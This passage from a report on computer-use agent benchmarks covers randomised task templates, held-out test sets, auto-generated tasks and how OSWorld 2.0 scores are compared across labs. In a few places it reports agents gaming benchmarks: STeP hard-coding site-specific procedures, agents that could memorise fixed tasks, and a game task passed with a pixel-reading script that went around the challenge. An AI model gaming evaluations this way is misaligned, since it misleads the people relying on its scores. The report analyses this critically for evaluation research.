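| What varies | Example |
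|---|---|
| Values in the instruction | Send $50, or send $200 |
| Wording | "Mark it done", or "Can you mark it done?" |
| Stored data | The phone has 3 contacts, or 50 |
| Starting state | The app opens on its home screen, or on a settings page |
| Appearance | Light or dark colors, a different company logo |
| Available tools | The agent gets a newer version of a function |
| Difficulty | The schedule has one gap to fill, or 21 |

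Few benchmarks vary more than one or two of these. *OpenApps* (2025) gives each of its 15 basic tasks several wordings and changes how the apps look. DigiWorld has 387 task templates and over 4,300 instances, and combines them with about ten data sets, ten visual themes and ten starting screens for each app, for a total of over 3.2 million valid combinations.

Each kind of change seems to affect the success rate. When D'Oro and colleagues changed only the values in DigiWorld's instructions, Claude's success rate rose or fell by an average of 19 percentage points. Changing only the stored data moved it by an average of 17 points, the visual theme by 16 and the starting screen by 14. These averages ignore direction, so chance inflates all of them. The differences between them are too small to rank the four kinds of change.

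### One AndroidWorld template, from draw to check

AndroidWorld's template for sending a text message shows how the checker keeps up with the changing values:

1. A random seed determines a phone number and a message. The software inserts both into the instruction.
2. The software resets an emulated Pixel 6 phone, sets its clock to 15:34 on October 15, 2023, and empties the message database.
3. The agent works on the phone until it stops or reaches the step limit, typically twice the number of steps a person needed.
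4. The checker reads the message database and looks for a message with that number and that text.
5. The software empties the database again, so that nothing carries over to the next task.

Here the checker only has to reuse the two values from the instruction. Other templates need more calculation. In one, the agent must edit a note, and the seed determines whether to add text at the top or bottom or replace the existing text. The checker then has to compute the correct final text from the original note and the chosen edit.

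Random data can also change the right answer by accident. When the agent has to list the events on a certain date, the software fills the calendar with other events to make the search realistic, and some of these could fall on the same date. Rawles and colleagues prevent this by attaching exclusion rules to such templates, which keep the extra events off that date.

### How success changes with the seed

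Rawles and colleagues ran their GPT-4 Turbo agent on all 116 templates with three different seeds. It completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks. With only 116 tasks per run, chance could explain much of that spread, so a second experiment is more informative. In it, they ran each of five templates 20 times with the same seed and 20 times with different seeds.

The agent failed every time at adding an expense and at editing a note when the seed stayed the same, but it succeeded fairly often at both when the seed varied, and the differences were statistically significant. The expense app shows its categories in a row that scrolls sideways. "Housing" and "Social" are immediately visible, but "Food" and "Other" are off the screen, and the agent never discovered that it could scroll. In the note task, replacing text takes a long press, a selection and a deletion before typing, while adding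 a line at the top is much simpler.

A developer who tested only the "Food" version would conclude that the agent can't record expenses, while one who tested only "Housing" would conclude that it can. Repeating either test 20 times would make the developer more confident in that conclusion. The agent's results also varied somewhat between runs with the same seed, even though the researchers had set the model to be as predictable as possible.

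The agent is much less capable than current ones, which can presumably scroll. The same problem can still arise whenever a seemingly unimportant value requires the agent to use a part of the software it handles badly.

### Templates in WorkArena and WorkArena++

*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) has 33 tasks in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT requests, staff records and similar work. Each task is a template, and filling the templates with prepared values gives 19,912 instances, an average of about 600 per task. Of these, 6,900 involve sorting and filtering lists, 5,000 involve filling in forms and 3,550 involve ordering from a catalog. The rest involve dashboards, menus and a knowledge base.

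Each task also comes with an oracle, a hand-written program that carries out the task in the browser. If the oracle can't finish an instance, the instance is probably broken, or an update to ServiceNow has changed the page. The oracle is useful because a checker alone could reject every agent without anyone noticing that success is impossible.

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) combines these small tasks into 341 longer workflows, such as setting up an account and ordering a laptop for a new employee. Every workflow comes in two forms, making 682 tasks, and each task has thousands of valid configurations. The software also picks one of ten fictional companies at the start of a run and changes the colors and logo to match.

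The two forms differ in where the agent finds its instructions. In one workflow, the agent has to clean up duplicate expenses. The explicit form lists the steps: open the expense list, filter it by a given code, and delete the duplicates. In the other form, the message contains little more than an instruction to complete the task. The agent must read a ticket on the screen, follow its reference to an article in the company's knowledge base, and apply the rules in that article. Both forms use the same software and require the same result, but the second takes much more work.

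WorkArena++ reserves seeds 0 to 9 for testing and leaves the others for training. An agent can therefore practice on any of the workflows, but not with the values used in the test.

### AppWorld's three variants

Each of AppWorld's 250 scenarios has three variants. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), a study that trains agents on AppWorld, the variants have similar instructions but involve different simulated users. *AppWorld-UL* describes the program behind each scenario. It chooses the user and the values, edits a copy of the database, and produces both the checks and a working solution. (The number of tasks available depends on the version. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) used a release with 90 training and 57 development tasks, compared with 105 and 60 in the AppWorld paper. The two test sets, with 168 and 417 tasks, are complete.)

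*SkillForge* (2026), another study of agent training, reports two scores for AppWorld. Task goal completion is the share of individual tasks that pass every check. Scenario goal completion is the share of scenarios in which the agent completes all three variants.

The second score is harder to earn and, as with checkpoints, depends on how failures are spread across scenarios. An agent that completes 80% of tasks could complete anywhere from 40% to 80% of scenarios, or about 51% if its results are independent. A high scenario score is therefore better evidence that the agent's method works for the scenario and not just with convenient values. The score is also coarser, because the ordinary test set has only 56 scenarios and one careless error can lower it by 1.8 points.

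### Setting the difficulty directly

In most benchmarks, nobody chose how difficulty would vary across tasks. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that runs on τ²-Bench averaged 59.6 steps for telecom tasks, about 27 for shop tasks and about 25 for airline tasks. Three models from 2024 and 2025 scored roughly 74% to 79% on the shop tasks and 34% to 49% on telecom. An average over the three domains would depend heavily on how many tasks each contributes.

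AgentCE-Bench instead has two settings that control the length and difficulty of a task. Every task is a grid of five rows and seven columns, such as a weekly course schedule, with some cells left empty. The number of empty cells, from 1 to 21, sets the length. For each empty cell, the agent chooses among 25 candidates, using functions to query their attributes.

Most wrong candidates break a rule for their cell, such as a maximum price, so the agent can eliminate them one at a time. Decoys satisfy the rule for their cell but make it impossible to satisfy the rules for the whole grid, such as a minimum number of credits. The number of decoys, from 0 to 25, sets the difficulty. When the software generates a task, it checks that each decoy leads to a violation of the rules for the whole grid, so only one solution remains.

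The tasks cover six subjects, including travel and meal planning. Each subject has one task for every combination of six lengths and nine decoy settings, for a total of 324 tasks. The smallest Qwen3.5 model completed 0.6% of them and the largest 84.9%. Scores fell steadily as the number of decoys rose.

This design gives good control over the tasks, which need few resources because they run from plain data files. But the tasks are less realistic, because real schedules rarely have exactly one solution. The agent can also call a function that reports whether the whole grid currently satisfies the rules, which few real tasks offer. Each subject has only one instance per combination of settings, so a small difference between neighboring settings may come from one unusually easy grid.

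| Benchmark | Templates or basic tasks | Instances | Dynamic-configuration level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 369 | 369 | Absent |
| WebArena | 241 | 812 | Partial |
| AppWorld | 250 | 750 | Partial |
| AgentCE-Bench | 6 subjects | 324 | Partial |
| WorkArena | 33 | 19,912 | Partial |
| WorkArena++ | 682 | Thousands per task | Full |
| AndroidWorld | 116 | Practically unlimited | Full |
| DigiWorld | 387 | Over 4,300, in 3.2 million combinations | Full |

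WorkArena is a borderline case. It gets "partial" because it picks from a prepared list and mostly doesn't change the company's stored data. D'Oro and colleagues are stricter and give AndroidWorld only partial credit too, since it doesn't vary appearance or background data independently of the task.

### Hard-coding and held-out tasks

Agent benchmarks are small, often a few hundred tasks, and many are public. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues point out in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) that a lookup table could in principle get a perfect score on many of them. They consider this a more serious problem than test questions leaking into a model's training data, because a developer can program knowledge of the tasks directly into the agent.

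Their main example is STeP, an agent that led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024 with a score of 35.8%. This was more than twice the best result in the original WebArena paper and over ten points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written procedures for the specific kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, several tasks involve visiting a user's profile on a copy of Reddit, which STeP did by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address.

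The procedure stops working if the site changes its addresses. An agent might use dozens of such procedures in one task, so even a small chance of failure in each adds up. Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse STeP's developers of cheating. STeP was meant to combine procedures for tasks known in advance, which is a sensible goal and might suit a company that uses the same three websites every day. The leaderboard score misleads only people who read it as a measure of how well an agent handles the web in general.

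Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark developers should hold back some test material, and that the broader the claim about an agent, the more this material should differ from what the agent's developers have seen. For a claim about one narrow kind of problem, new examples are enough. A flight-booking agent needs to face changed conditions, such as a redesigned website. An agent for the web in general needs entirely new tasks, and a fully general agent needs new domains. By their count, only 8 of 33 agent benchmarks had a suitable held-out set or planned one, including 3 of the 18 meant to cover a whole domain. Seventeen of the 33 had no held-out set and no stated plan for one.

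By this standard, the reserved seeds in WorkArena++ hold back only new examples of the same tasks. The same applies to AndroidWorld, whose 116 templates are public. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a score of 100% on it, compared with 80% for the people Rawles and colleagues tested. The system's developers studied an initial version on the benchmark, then changed it to improve its reliability. The resulting agent may well be very good at these apps, but its score is little evidence of how it would do on a new template.

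### Why new names and dates aren't enough

STeP's shortcut would work for any username, so drawing a new name for each run wouldn't have exposed it. The earlier example of the meeting with Dana has the same weakness. A developer could write a short program that opens the first email from the airline, reads the landing time, adds an hour, and moves the meeting to the next free hour in the calendar. A template with 50 names, 100 dates and 20 landing times has 100,000 instances, and this program could pass all of them.

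| Change to the task | Correct result | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Dana becomes Priya, Thursday becomes Tuesday, and the flight lands at 11:30 | The meeting moves to 12:30, which is free | Passes |
| A second email corrects the landing time in the first | The meeting follows the second email | Fails, because it reads the first |
| The email gives the landing time in another time zone | The agent converts the time before choosing an hour | Fails, because it uses the time as written |
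| The day is full, and the user has said to cancel in that case | The agent cancels the meeting and tells Dana | Fails, because it can only move meetings |

Three extra tasks test more than the other 99,999 instances do, because each requires a different procedure. New values are still useful because they prevent an agent from passing by replaying recorded clicks or memorized answers. But the number of instances, which benchmark papers tend to highlight, is a poor measure of how varied the work is.

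It isn't always clear from the template which values change the procedure. In AndroidWorld, "Food" looks like any other value for the expense category, but it forces the agent to scroll. Developers often discover such differences only by running agents on the tasks.

### Environments that generate new tasks

Writing new procedures by hand is slow, so some researchers have begun to automate it. In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) started with 100 OSWorld tasks and had a language model turn each one into a harder or broader version, then repeated the process on the new tasks for a total of four rounds. Before each round, the system checks a group of agents' results to see which of the current tasks they have mastered.

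A new task must keep the core of the old one so that researchers can follow it from round to round. It must also add something that can be checked separately, so the same work with new names doesn't qualify. The system rejects a proposed task if its final state can't be observed or if it would take more than 85% of the 50 allowed steps.

The checker then has to change as well. The system breaks the new instruction into separate requirements and keeps, modifies, removes or adds checks to match. A requirement that the software can't observe stays on record as a gap. Several tests follow:

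- The checker must reject the starting state, since otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing.
- A separate AI agent, which can't see the checker's work, produces a state in which the task is complete, and the checker must accept it. This also shows that a solution exists.
- For each individual check, the system creates a state with the corresponding error and confirms that the check fails.
- The two sides review each other's work for missing requirements and wrong expected values.

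The checks covered 92.5% of the requirements in 962 generated tasks. People who reviewed 400 runs by the model Kimi K2.6 agreed with the checker's verdict 84% of the time overall, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds. Even at 89%, about one verdict in nine differs from a person's, which is a lot when few runs succeed.

Five agents fully completed an average of 77.6% of the original tasks, 35.8% of those in the first new round and 16.4% of those in the fourth. The first drop is hard to interpret because the checkers changed along with the tasks. After that, the average score with partial credit fell from 60.6 to 47.5, while runs grew from 27 to 39 steps. Qwen-3.7-Plus used an average of 47 of its 50 allowed steps in the last round, so part of the decline probably came from agents running out of steps.

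From the first new round to the fourth, there is little sign that the system tailored its tasks to the weaknesses of the agents it observed. The three agents that guided the process lost an average of 13.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the other two. GPT-5.5, which wrote the tasks and checkers, was one of those other two. It had the lowest average score in the last round, so writing the test apparently gave it no advantage.

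The 100 tasks in each round are fixed, like OSWorld's, so a developer could memorize them once they are public. Being able to generate another round protects against this. The generated tasks also use much more of the software. The fourth round involves 464 distinct operations, compared with 127 in the original tasks, although all the generated tasks are still derived from the same 100 OSWorld tasks.

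### What variation costs

A benchmark that allows more combinations will also produce more broken tasks. For example, a template might ask the agent to send $200 from an account that holds $50. DigiWorld's software checks for such problems before any agent runs. It confirms that the task is possible with the data, that names and account numbers in the inserted records match the rest of the database, and that the task isn't already complete. It tests the last of these by running the checker on the starting state.

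AndroidWorld has setup code for each template but no such test of every combination. *MAPLE* (2026), which presents a phone agent, reports that some AndroidWorld tasks fail because of badly chosen parameters and that some checks reject valid alternative routes.

Instances that work can still differ in difficulty. A WorkArena form may have one field to fill in or 26, and a filter may have one condition or five. If one agent draws the short forms and another the long ones, the comparison is unfair. Averaging over instances helps, but it takes a large number of them. Drouin and colleagues used ten per task. GPT-4o's overall score of 42.7% had a standard error of 1.5 points, but its score of 80% on the single knowledge-base task had a standard error of 12.2 points.

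Repeating the same instance does little to reduce this uncertainty. In DigiWorld, the agents failed every run on about 68% of the combinations tested and succeeded every time on about 32%. Almost all the variation was between combinations, so a second run of the same one added little information. D'Oro and colleagues simulated how often error margins designed to contain the true score 95% of the time would do so. Margins based only on repeated runs contained it 17% of the time. Accounting for the choice of combinations raised this to 56%, and also accounting for the choice of templates raised it to 95%.

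Giving every agent the same seeds makes the comparison fairer because they all face the same forms. But anyone can generate the instances for WorkArena++'s ten test seeds and study them in advance, which makes them a fixed public test again. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing new seeds after the agents are final and giving the same ones to every agent. Older scores then come from different instances, so comparing fairly with older agents means rerunning them.

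## Does any benchmark combine all four properties?

None of the fourteen benchmarks in this table rates "full" on all four properties, and none reaches even "partial" on all four.

| Benchmark | Cross-application tasks | Checkpoints | Hidden information | Dynamic configuration | Reason for a disputed grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Each website counts as an application |
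| WorkArena++ | Absent | Absent | Partial | Full | All the work happens on one website |
| OSWorld | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Only a minority of tasks clearly need a fact from beyond the opening screen |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Full | Partial | Partial | Absent | Few tasks change during the run or require a question |
| WindowsWorld | Full | Partial | Partial | Absent | – |
| AndroidWorld | Partial | Absent | Absent | Full | Most instructions already contain the values the agent needs |
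| AppWorld | Full | Absent | Partial | Partial | Each scenario has only three variants |
| τ-bench | Absent | Absent | Full | Absent | Only the models' wording differs between runs |
| τ-Banking | Full | Absent | Full | Absent | The bank's documents have their own search functions, so they count as a second application |
| The Agent Company | Full | Partial | Partial | Absent | Colleagues hold some of the facts, but most are in files |
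| Gaia2 | Full | Partial | Full | Absent | The checker compares individual actions with the expected ones |
| CHI-Bench | Full | Partial | Full | Absent | A scorecard of separate checks accompanies the pass-or-fail verdict |
| Toolathlon | Full | Absent | Partial | Absent | Some data can change between runs, but not by design |
| AutomationBench | Full | Absent | Partial | Absent | The agent has to find the company's policies itself |

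Seven of the fourteen benchmarks in the table reach at least "partial" on three of the four properties. Each of the seven lacks either checkpoints or dynamic configuration, and no benchmark in the table has both. Five score checkpoints but use fixed tasks, and four vary their tasks but score only at the end.

The likely reason is labor, since a task with 27 checkpoints may need each newly drawn value entered in many places. The task-generating system by Wang and colleagues can rewrite individual checks along with a task, though its verdicts sometimes differed from people's.

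The disputed grade that matters most is CHI-Bench's "absent" for dynamic configuration, because a "partial" there would give it at least "partial" on every property. Chen and colleagues include a range of starting states in their formal description of a task, but they draw from that range while building the benchmark, and each of the 75 finished tasks stays the same. Some Toolathlon tasks use live data, so they can change unintentionally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes freezing the financial data to prevent this.

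OSWorld 2.0's "full" grade for cross-application tasks is also debatable. The instruction and setup require at least two applications in 64.8% of its tasks, but the developers label only 42.6% as combining facts from several independent sources. The first figure seems closer to what the grade measures. If an agent has to apply a rule from a chat message in a spreadsheet, the task has only one source, but the agent still has to carry information between applications.

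### Why authors' tables favor their own benchmarks

Benchmark papers often contain a table like this one, with the paper's own benchmark in the last row. Chen and colleagues compare CHI-Bench with 29 other benchmarks on nine features, and only CHI-Bench has all nine.

The result depends heavily on the choice of features. One of the nine is whether the benchmark is about healthcare, so none of the ten general-purpose benchmarks can have all nine. Another is whether agents call functions, which counts against HealthAdminBench, the closest competitor, because its agents use a screen. None of the nine is about variation between runs, where CHI-Bench would do badly.

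Even with neutral features, a long enough list makes almost any benchmark look unique. Suppose each benchmark had an independent 50% chance of having each of nine features. The chance that at least one of 29 benchmarks had them all would be

1 − (1 − 1/2^9)^29 ≈ 5.5%

So an author who lists a new benchmark's nine features will probably find no other benchmark that has them all, whether or not the combination is important.

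Some features aren't clearly improvements either. Chen and colleagues give benchmarks a tick for using a language model as a judge, and *OSWorld 2.0* lists model-based evaluation among its advances over the original OSWorld. A model can judge work that a script can't, such as whether an email is appropriate, but it can also make mistakes that a script wouldn't. A benchmark that can check everything with a script arguably has the better checker, but Chen and colleagues give it a cross for not using a model.

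Most of the remaining disagreements come from definitions, such as whether a browser is one application or whether a fact that the agent can look up counts as hidden. For example, Chen and colleagues find no hidden state in Toolathlon, but this report rates it "partial". Omissions also cause disagreements, as the table by Xu and colleagues leaves out two benchmarks.

*OSWorld 2.0* compares two different models to show that its tasks are longer than those in MyPCBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes an average of 45.8 steps on MyPCBench, while Claude Opus 4.7 takes 318.4 on OSWorld 2.0. The paper also reports an average of 253.3 steps for Sonnet 4.6 on its own tasks. Using Sonnet 4.6 for both, the OSWorld 2.0 tasks still take more than five times as many steps, but the gap is smaller than the one the paper emphasizes.

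This can happen without bad faith. Researchers build a benchmark because they think existing ones lack something, and they naturally make that the subject of their table. They also know their own benchmark in detail and may know the others only from published papers. The table of four properties has a similar problem, since adding a column for realism or task length would change which benchmarks look strongest.

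### How OSWorld 2.0 builds its tasks

OSWorld 2.0 is designed to combine most of these difficulties in realistic desktop work. XLANG Lab and its collaborators released it in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and 69.6% take more than an hour. Agents use an average of 2.44 applications or services per task.

A small group of trained annotators proposed about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials and documentation, then built tasks from online discussions and their own work. The developers also asked a language model for ideas, but its proposals tended to have unrealistic files and combine unrelated operations.

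Many tasks take place partly on 31 imitation websites, including an email service called MailHub, a bank called VaultBank and a chat service called TeamChat. Real websites would change their layouts or block automated visitors. On the imitation sites, the developers can set the data before a run, and the checker can read it afterward.

The imitation sites also let the software change a task while the agent is working. In one task, an accountant's agent fills in a purchase order form according to a manager's rules in TeamChat. During the run, new messages add an exception for a camera, raise the hardware budget limit from $1,000 to $2,000, and change the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules only once will fill in the form using outdated rules.

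A simulated user answers the agent's questions, using only the facts the developers gave it for that task. In a visa application, for example, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the program costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the difference and asked for a new certificate. The replacement arrived in a hidden folder under a random file name, which the agent found suspicious, so it asked again. Few real applicants would deliver a document that way, so the agent was probably reacting to a quirk of the benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* presents the second question as good judgment, and it may well have been.

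When the run ends, the checker scores the final state against weighted checkpoints, which average 27.25 per task. Some tasks have separate checks for harmful side effects, such as leaked passwords.

### The expense-claim task

One of the tasks asks the agent to claim the costs of attending an academic conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The user says that the receipts are in MailHub, that VaultBank shows the charges, and that an earlier claim contains the user's personal details. The agent has to do roughly the following:

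1. Read the reimbursement guideline, which is open in a word processor. It gives an account code for each kind of expense and lists the documents to attach.
2. Find the receipts for the conference, the flights and two Airbnb stays. One receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, then a service fee and taxes, and finally a total of $2,353.99. The agent has to claim the total.
3. Open the earlier claim to get the employee number and cost center, which appear nowhere else.
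4. Compare the receipts for flights and accommodation with the four travel charges in the bank account.
5. Prepare three documents containing images of the evidence.
6. Fill in five expense lines on ExpenseFlow, the claims website, attach the documents, choose an approver and submit the claim.

While the agent works, a new email can arrive that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

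The task crosses applications, because the claim is wrong if the agent misreads a code in the guideline or an amount in the mailbox. It also combines three kinds of hidden information: the employee number is in an old record, the email doesn't exist when the run starts, and only the user can resolve the inconsistency.

In the run that *OSWorld 2.0* describes, the agent submitted the claim at step 492 of the 500 allowed and earned a partial score of 0.76. The claim had the wrong location for the daily allowance, and its attachments were missing a few images. Under strict completion the run counts as a failure, and an employer's accounts department might well have sent the claim back too. The account of the run doesn't mention the agent responding to a new email or asking the user a question, so the 0.76 is weak evidence that it can do either.

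### How many tasks are like this?

The expense claim is not typical. The developers labeled each task with the challenges it contains, and a task can have several labels.

| What the agent has to do | Tasks | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Combine facts from several independent sources | 46 | 42.6% |
| Infer a necessary fact that the instruction doesn't state | 43 | 39.8% |
| Decide which of several conflicting sources to trust | 39 | 36.1% |
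| Respond to new information during the run | 10 | 9.3% |
| Ask the user for something | 6 | 5.6% |

The first three usually test whether an agent can find and interpret information that is already available. Only the last two meet the standard for "full" hidden information. Since the expense claim has both labels, at most 15 tasks (about 14% of the benchmark) have either label, and at most six have both. OSWorld 2.0 therefore contains tasks that combine three of the four properties, but its overall score mostly reflects other tasks.

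Of the four properties, *OSWorld 2.0* lacks only dynamic configuration. Within a release, every run of the expense claim has the same receipts, employee number and bank charges, and the paper describes no random seed or template that would change them. Each release comes with a list of digital fingerprints for the task files, so evaluators can confirm they are using identical tasks. The first release is labeled v2026.06.24. If a task needs a correction, the developers publish a new release and leave the old one unchanged.

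Keeping the task fixed makes scores from the same release easier to compare, but an agent that had seen the task before could enter $2,353.99 without opening the receipt. The injected messages don't prevent this because they are fixed too, so the agent could know the manager's new budget limit before the manager announces it.

Varying the tasks would be possible but awkward. Software could easily change the amounts on the imitation bank site, which are in a data file. But the receipt is an adapted real document, and its amount has to match the bank charge, the correct claim and every relevant checkpoint.

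### Results at release

The best agent in the original results was Claude Opus 4.8, run at its highest reasoning setting and allowed several tool calls per step. It completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for one pass through the benchmark. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks with a partial score of 49.5%, for about $25 per task.

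More reasoning can raise a model's partial score without helping it complete more tasks. According to Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a partial score of 33.9% at its medium reasoning setting and 41.5% at its maximum. Its strict completion rate was 9.3% at medium and 8.3% at maximum, a difference of one task.

Strict completion falls steeply as tasks get longer. Two annotators estimated how long a skilled person would need for each task, and the developers divided the tasks into five groups by the combined estimate.

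| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are not conclusive, because an agent with a 10% chance of completing each of the 17 longest tasks would still fail all of them about one time in six. The times are also approximate, since the annotators chose ranges such as "10–30 min" and the developers combined the midpoints.

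Running out of steps explains little of the decline for GPT-5.5. The developers found that step or time limits substantially affected only one of its 108 runs, and its completion rate was about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. The limits mattered more for Claude Opus 4.7, affecting 26 runs. Longer tasks probably also have more checkpoints, which would make strict completion harder even if the agent were equally careful throughout.

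Short tasks can also be difficult. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents, which the developers define as an average partial score below 0.3. Some involve things that people do without thinking. On a hotel booking site, for instance, a pop-up keeps moving around the screen. A person follows it with the mouse and closes it, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where it used to be.

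### Did hidden information cause the failures?

If an agent fails a task that contains hidden information, the hidden information may have had nothing to do with it. The agent might have produced a file in the wrong format, or never reached the difficult part. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore examines the runs of three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3, and gives each run a label for every challenge in its task:

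- "Handled" means that the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it.
- "Blocked" means that the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
- "Untested" means that the agent never reached the challenge, failed for another reason or found a way around it.

Claude Opus 4.7's run on the visa application counts as handled for the difficulty of asking the user, although a problem in the checker kept it from a perfect score. MiniMax M3's run on the purchase order counts as blocked, because the agent caught only some of the late corrections. GPT-5.5's run on a browser game counts as untested, because the agent reached the required score with a script that read the game's pixels and sent the key presses, which avoided the difficulty of reacting from screenshots.

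These labels are more informative than a plain success rate, but they may undercount failures to notice hidden information, because "untested" includes runs in which the agent never diagnosed the challenge. For example, an agent that submits the expense claim without checking the mailbox again, and so never sees the new email, could be labeled "untested" even though the email is meant to test for that mistake.

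*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents score lowest when they have to recover or keep track of hidden information, but the partial scores by challenge don't support this for the two stronger models.

| Tasks that involve | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any challenge (all 108 tasks) | 49.1% | 49.5% |
| Keeping track of many items | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Inferring an unstated fact | 50.4% | 47.3% |
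| Conflicting sources | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| New information during the run | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Following a tutorial | 43.2% | 37.5% |

Both models did about as well on tasks with unstated facts as on the whole benchmark, and worse on tasks with tutorials. Each fully completed 3 of the 10 tasks that change during the run, more than twice its overall rate. Ten tasks are too few to conclude that changes make a task easier, but the scores provide no evidence that changes were the main obstacle. Support for the paper's conclusion has to come from its labels and its close reading of individual runs, which show agents missing late messages and submitting work when they should have asked.

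### Newer scores

Scores have risen a lot since June. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, completes 41.7% of the tasks and has a partial score of 77.9%. These figures imply that it earned about 62% of the available credit on the tasks it failed, compared with about 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, which also completed fewer tasks.

The table below combines results from Anthropic, OpenAI, *OSWorld 2.0* and Steel.dev. A dash means that no strict score accompanies the result.

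| Model or agent | Partial | Strict | Who ran it | What they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic | August release with further fixes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | Anthropic | August release with further fixes |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular | Release not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI | August release, offline subset |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | – | OpenAI | August release, offline subset |
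| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | – | The benchmark's developers | August release, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Google | August release, offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI | Release not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta | August release |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's developers | June release |

Claude Opus 5 appears in the table three times, with partial scores from 68.3% to 75.4%. Every other 2026 flagship in the table except Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 has a partial score within or close to that range, so the table is not a reliable ranking.

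Two agents can swap places depending on whether they are ranked by partial or strict scores. Simular's agent Sai has a higher partial score than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, but it completes fewer tasks. Epoch AI plots strict scores, while Steel.dev ranks by partial scores because it says they separate agents better. Neither choice is wrong, but readers could easily mistake a partial score for the share of tasks finished. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0 is a partial score, and the share of finished tasks is probably much lower.

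The tasks differ as well. The August release, v2026.08.08, changed tasks and grading, and the developers advise comparing scores only within a release. The results for OpenAI's models and Gemini 4 Argon use only the tasks that work without an internet connection. It isn't clear how much easier this subset is. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same on it (70.2%) as in an earlier evaluation by Anthropic (70.6%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on the subset and 62.6% in its original announcement. Each model's two runs may also differ in other settings.

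Anthropic's September figures need the most care. The company used the August release with the developers' later corrections and its own fixes to task setup and grading scripts, which it had reported to the developers. It also used Claude Opus 4.8 for the model-based checks, whereas the developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June. The change of model probably matters little, since those checks accounted for only 11.53% of the total score in the original benchmark.

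OpenAI calls these changes "modified tasks and modified grading" and leaves Claude Fable 5.1's score out of its comparison. Anthropic also says the figures aren't directly comparable with results from earlier releases. The fixes may well make the benchmark more accurate, since an agent can do everything right and still fail a broken task. But Claude Opus 5's partial score is 4.8 points higher than in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, and Claude Fable 5's is 6.8 points higher. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 5.3 points, so the different test conditions could account for the whole lead.

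Comparisons within Anthropic's results are sounder, because it evaluated three Claude models under the same conditions and averaged five runs of each. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 2.1 percentage points more tasks than Claude Opus 5, or about two tasks out of 108. Its safeguards may have reduced that lead, because Anthropic gave the model zero for any task in which they intervened.

The number of runs also affects the other scores. Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging five runs avoids this upward bias.

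Leaderboards tend to hide these differences. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* puts Anthropic's 77.9% directly above OpenAI's 72.6% in a single column of partial scores, although one comes from the altered tasks and the other from the offline subset. Steel.dev also uses one column, but it explains most of the differences in a note beside each result. It lists Muse Spark 1.3's 32.0% as the best strict score it tracks, even though its note on Claude Fable 5.1 mentions 41.7%. As of late November 2026, it had no results for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

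The most useful comparison between companies' models may be one of the least prominent, run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark. Snorkel gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same limit of 500 steps. Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.3%, a difference of four or five tasks.

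## How often is the benchmark's verdict wrong?

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In most of these cases the agent had done the task and the checker missed it. In the others, the agent couldn't have completed the task in the environment it was given.

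Benchmarks also sometimes credit an agent for work it did badly or not at all. Such a false success makes the agent look stronger than it is. For anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent, this is worse than a false failure, where the benchmark marks correct work as failed and makes the agent look weaker than it is. Researchers have measured false successes less often than false failures.

### Four places where a score can go wrong

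Dong and colleagues divide the production of a score into four stages, each with its own kind of error.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Example |
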